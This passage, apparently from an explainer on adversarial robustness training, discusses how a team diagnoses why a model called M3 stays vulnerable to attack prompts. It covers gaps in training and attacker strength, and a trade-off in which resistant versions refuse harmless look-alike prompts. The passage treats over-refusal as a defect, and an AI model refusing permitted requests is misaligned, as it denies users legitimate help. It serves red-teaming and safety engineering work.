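A limit on training is easier to identify. If M3 fails on the prompts it has just trained on, the cause may be too little training, contradictory labels or a method that doesn't suit the data. If M3 resists those prompts but fails on new ones from the same family, it needs more varied examples. And if every version that resists the attacks also refuses too many harmless prompts that resemble them, more rounds of the same training are unlikely to remove that trade-off. The team could instead try better-matched harmless data, a different training method, or a separate classifier that screens conversations.

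More than one of these explanations can be true. A team might replace a saturated test, discover that M3 fails on 20% of the harder prompts, and then find that its usual attacker can't produce such prompts for training. The team would then need a new attacker before starting another round.
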